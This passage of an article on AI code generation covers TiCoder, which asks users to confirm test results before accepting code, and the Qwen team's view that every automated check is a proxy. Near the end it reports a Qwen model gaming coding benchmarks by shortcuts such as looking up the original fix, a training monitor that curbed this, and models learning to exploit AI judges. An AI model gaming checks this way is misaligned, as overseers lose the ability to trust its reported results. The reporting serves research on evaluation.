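This procedure can catch mistakes that people miss. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and prohibited repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification should also have required every shared element to appear in the result.

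But the known results need a source. If an AI model supplies [1, 2, 3, 4] as the correct result for the user's list, the second specification in the table will accept it and the third will reject it. Lahiri concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, so the practical problem is to ask the user as few questions as possible.

### Two questions before the code

TiCoder, which Lahiri developed with colleagues, chooses those questions by finding where candidate programs differ. An AI model writes several programs and several tests, each with an input and an expected result. TiCoder runs every test on every program and shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail. The user says whether the expected result is right, wrong or undefined. After a "right" or "wrong", TiCoder discards the programs that don't fit the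 answer. If every test split the programs exactly in half, five such answers would reduce 32 programs to one.

For the two lists in the previous example, a useful test is to ask the user whether the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2, 2]. A user who answers "no" has shown that the result shouldn't contain repeats, without having to raise the issue or write a rule.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried TiCoder with 15 participants. Nine came from academia, though Lahiri calls the participants professional developers. Each participant did three short programming tasks, each with a different assistant. In each task, they had to identify the one correct program among five. An AI model had written the four faulty programs, and the correct one was the reference solution from the task's benchmark. One assistant showed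 all five programs. The other two first asked the participant about two tests and discarded programs based on the answers.

| | No questions | Yes-or-no questions | User supplies the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks answered correctly** | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| **Average time** | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| **Reported mental load, out of 100** | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise to 84% and both reductions in mental load were statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not. There is no sign that answering two questions slowed people down.

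Users can also give wrong answers. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that result approved it, but half of those who had to supply the result themselves answered 3. TiCoder treats every answer as correct, so a wrong one makes it discard every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting people skip a question.

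The study's design favoured TiCoder in two ways. The researchers chose tasks for which the model could write useful tests, and made sure each test would catch one or two of the faulty programs. They also told participants what the program should do. The experiment therefore shows that people can recognize a program that fits a stated intention, but not that the questions help them work out what they want.

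A larger test used a simulated user who always answered correctly. GPT-4's top-ranked program was correct for 67% of 427 simple Python problems before the user answered any questions, and for 82% after one yes-or-no question. Fakhoury and colleagues treat such gains as an upper limit. Today's models would also need less help with problems this simple.

Shared misreadings are a problem for TiCoder too. If all the candidate programs agree because the model follows one convention, as the six programs at UT Austin did, no test distinguishes them, and TiCoder ranks the question that would expose the misreading last. Showing the user a few ordinary examples of the program's results, even where the candidates agree, would let the user object.

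TiCoder was also designed for single functions, and Lahiri lists larger programs among the open problems because generating many versions of them is expensive. But generating many plans is cheap, since ten plans for the game maker would cost less than $5 at the price of the music program's plan. Before the expensive work began, a system could ask the teacher about features that appear in only some of the plans, such as the sharing links. Nobody in these studies tested this.

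### Every automated check is a proxy

*The Verification Horizon* is more pessimistic about automated checking. The Qwen team argues that every test, grading list or AI judge is only a proxy for what people intend. People often can't state their full expectations until they see a result that violates them, and nobody can predict all such results.

The team wants checks that are cheap enough to use at scale, faithful to the user's intention and hard to fool, but finds that most methods have only two of these qualities. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool, but they cover little of what the user wants. AI judges are cheap and cover more, but a model can learn to exploit them as it improves. Checks by human experts are faithful and hard to fool, but too slow and expensive to use on everything.

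Training makes the weakness worse because it rewards whatever passes the check. On three coding benchmarks, a Qwen model passed an average of 28.6% of tasks by suspicious means, such as looking up the original fix. When the team added a monitor that penalized this behaviour during training, the figure fell to 0.6%, and the share of tasks solved without shortcuts rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. A proxy can therefore improve greatly without becoming perfect, although the team had to keep updating the monitor as the model found new shortcuts. The argument also applies to the team's own work on evaluator agents, because the team scored them by their agreement with test suites.

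The Qwen team and Lahiri agree that users are the best judges of what they intend, but they consult users at different times. With TiCoder, Lahiri consults the user before the user accepts any code. The Qwen team used an AI model to label the reactions of software engineers at Alibaba in about 125,000 sessions with a coding assistant, and trained models on the results. This requires no extra effort from the engineers, but most of their messages give no clear signal. After the opening request, 20% were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral.

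Among the negative messages, 57% concerned errors in execution and 21% concerned misunderstandings. Checking the work against the assistant's own reading of the request could have caught many of the execution errors but few of the misunderstandings. Asking a question beforehand might have prevented some of the misunderstandings, though not those in which the engineer learned something from seeing the result. For example, the teacher might approve a list of features that includes sharing links, then change her mind when a pupil's game appears online under his full name.
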